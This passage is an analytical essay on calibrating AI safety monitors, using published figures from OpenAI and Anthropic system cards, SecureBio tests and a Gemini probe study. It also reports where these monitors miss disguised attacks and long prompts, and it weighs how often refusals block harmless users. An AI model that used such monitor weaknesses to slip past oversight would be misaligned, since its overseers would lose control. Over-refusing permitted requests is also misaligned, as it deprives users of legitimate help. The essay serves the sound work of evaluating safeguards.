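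| Harmful queries | False-alarm rate | LLR of a flag | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0499% | 7.5 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0491% | 7.5 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.041% | 7.7 | 18% |
| 1 in 2,500 | 0.014% | 8.8 | 72% |

When harmful queries are as rare as 1 in 100,000, the flag rate nearly equals the false-alarm rate, and for any rare harm it is a cautious upper limit on that rate. But almost nothing about precision can be inferred from it, because a 0.05% flag rate could come from a system that is nearly always wrong when it refuses or from one that is usually right. Anthropic would have to label a random sample of the flagged queries to find out which, and a few hundred would be enough for a rough answer.

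A flag rate is also a poor measure of progress on its own. It falls when false alarms become rarer, but also when the detector misses more attacks or attackers go elsewhere. Anthropic's attack tests guard against the possibility that the detector is missing more attacks, but they don't provide the detection rate that the formula needs, because people paid to break a system are not typical attackers and the tests count methods that work on most of the forbidden questions rather than individual harmful queries that went unnoticed.

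### Recall and review tiers at OpenAI

Some developers publish the detection rate instead, under the name recall. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published in July with a family of models, describes a monitor with two tiers. The first tier, a fast classifier, determines whether a conversation is about biology and chemistry or about cybersecurity. The second, a language model trained to reason about safety rules, determines whether an answer is dangerous enough to block.

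The first tier selects conversations by topic rather than harm, which changes both the proportion of harmful conversations and the kind of harmless ones that reach the second tier. Suppose one conversation in 100 is about biology, one in 100,000 is harmful, and all the harmful ones are about biology. Of the conversations that reach the second tier, one in 1,000 is harmful. The harmless ones are also all about biology, so a threshold based on ordinary conversations would be misleading.

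On a deliberately difficult test set, the recall of the whole system was:

| Domain | From the prompt | From the answer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

If the overall figure counts a case as caught when either the prompt check or the answer check flags it, the two checks miss many of the same cases. Together they missed 5% of the biology cases and 19% of the cybersecurity cases. If their errors were independent, they would have missed about 1% and 5%. For cybersecurity, adding the prompt check to the answer check raised the share of cases caught by less than one percentage point.

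OpenAI gives no precision or false-alarm rate with these figures, so a reader can't work out how much evidence a flag provides, or whether the 80.6% recall reflects a weak monitor or a strict threshold. The test set mixes borderline cases from real traffic, cases found by investigators and synthetic examples, so recall on ordinary attacks could be quite different.

The company acknowledges that its cybersecurity safeguards get in the way of harmless users. It estimates that the safeguards for the largest GPT-5.6 model block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier ones. Users whose prompt is blocked can easily retry it on a less capable model, which lowers the cost of a false alarm and so justifies a lower threshold. If the option to retry removed 90% of that cost, the Bayes threshold on the natural log of the likelihood ratio would fall by 2.3.

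Some of OpenAI's monitors can also pause a response instead of blocking it. When a classifier reading the activations of one of the two larger models predicts a harmful answer, the system pauses the text while a second check determines whether to continue. A pause is a minor inconvenience to a harmless user, so the first classifier can be allowed many more false alarms than one that blocks outright.

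SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, measured both error rates for the model described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) by sending it biology requests with its safeguards switched on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones. The largest GPT-5.6 model refused 66.2% and allowed 99%.

| Model | Requests correctly refused | Benign requests refused | Likelihood ratio of a refusal |
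|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.2% | 1.0% | 66 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | 4.7% | 18 |

A refusal by Astra is thus weaker evidence that the request was harmful, although Astra stops more harmful requests. Whether the change is an improvement depends on the error costs. The detection rate rose by 16.7 percentage points and the false-alarm rate by 3.7, a ratio of 4.5. If one biology request in 1,000 should be refused, Astra's behaviour has the lower expected cost only when a miss is at least 220 times as bad as a false alarm. That condition seems easy to meet for help with biological weapons, but it may not hold for the milder requests that such a test can include. These rates combine the model's own refusals with the external safeguards, so they can't show how the monitor alone changed.

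Both cards also describe steps for whole accounts. An account that reaches a defined level of risk can receive a deeper automated review and sometimes a human one. OpenAI may then monitor the account more closely, restrict what it can do, ask the user to apply to a verified-access programme, or suspend the account. These steps resemble the series of thresholds that results when each action has its own costs, but OpenAI has not published the risk levels or the error rates at each step.

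OpenAI makes Astra refuse a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts it considers high-risk. Bayes' rule supports treating such accounts differently. If past behaviour makes an account 100 times as likely to be malicious, the log-likelihood ratio required from its next message falls by 4.6 (the natural log of 100). OpenAI's adjustment goes further than lowering the threshold, because it widens the definition of what the model should refuse. Verified security researchers, by contrast, can get help that the standard rules would block.

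### Calibration steps the companies use and omit

All these systems treat the two kinds of error differently, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic tune their thresholds on labelled or mostly harmless data instead of using a default probability of 50%. All three companies use a cascade. Anthropic also combines scores on the log-odds scale, which is the recommended scale in theory. None of the published designs converts raw scores to LLRs, derives the threshold from a stated base rate, or checks that a score represents the strength of evidence it should.

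Converting scores to likelihood ratios would change nothing for a monitor with one action and one threshold, because a search over thresholds finds the same cut on either scale. Kramár and colleagues trained their probe on 1,969 attacks and 1,206 ordinary prompts, so even if it were perfectly calibrated, its log-odds would be about 0.5 too high as log likelihood ratios. The threshold search corrects for this automatically. A probe must also be retrained for each new model, and counting refusals on harmless traffic is quicker than repeating a full calibration.

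The lack of realistic attacks is another reason for leaving out LLRs, but it has only a modest effect on the LLR of a flag. At the lenient threshold, the selected Gemini probe caught 91% of short attacks and 58% of disguised ones. Measured against ordinary traffic, a flag has an LLR of 4.9 for short attacks and 4.4 for disguised ones. The choice of harmless prompts matters more. If benign security questions replace ordinary traffic, the LLR of a flag for short attacks falls to 2.6. Uncertainty about the attacks has a larger effect when the probe does not flag a case, since the LLR is then −2.4 for short attacks and −0.9 for disguised ones. A developer who distrusts the attack data should therefore be more cautious about clearing cases than about interpreting flags.

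The case for converting scores to LLRs is strongest in the parts of these systems that now use the most thresholds. A company that reviews accounts has to combine evidence from many messages, and one that can pause, block, restrict or suspend needs to know how strong the evidence is as well as which case ranks higher. The long prompts in the Gemini study show that even a single threshold can fail when the score scale changes with prompt length. An LLR fitted to whole accounts, or separately for short and long prompts, would replace several thresholds that someone otherwise has to tune one by one.
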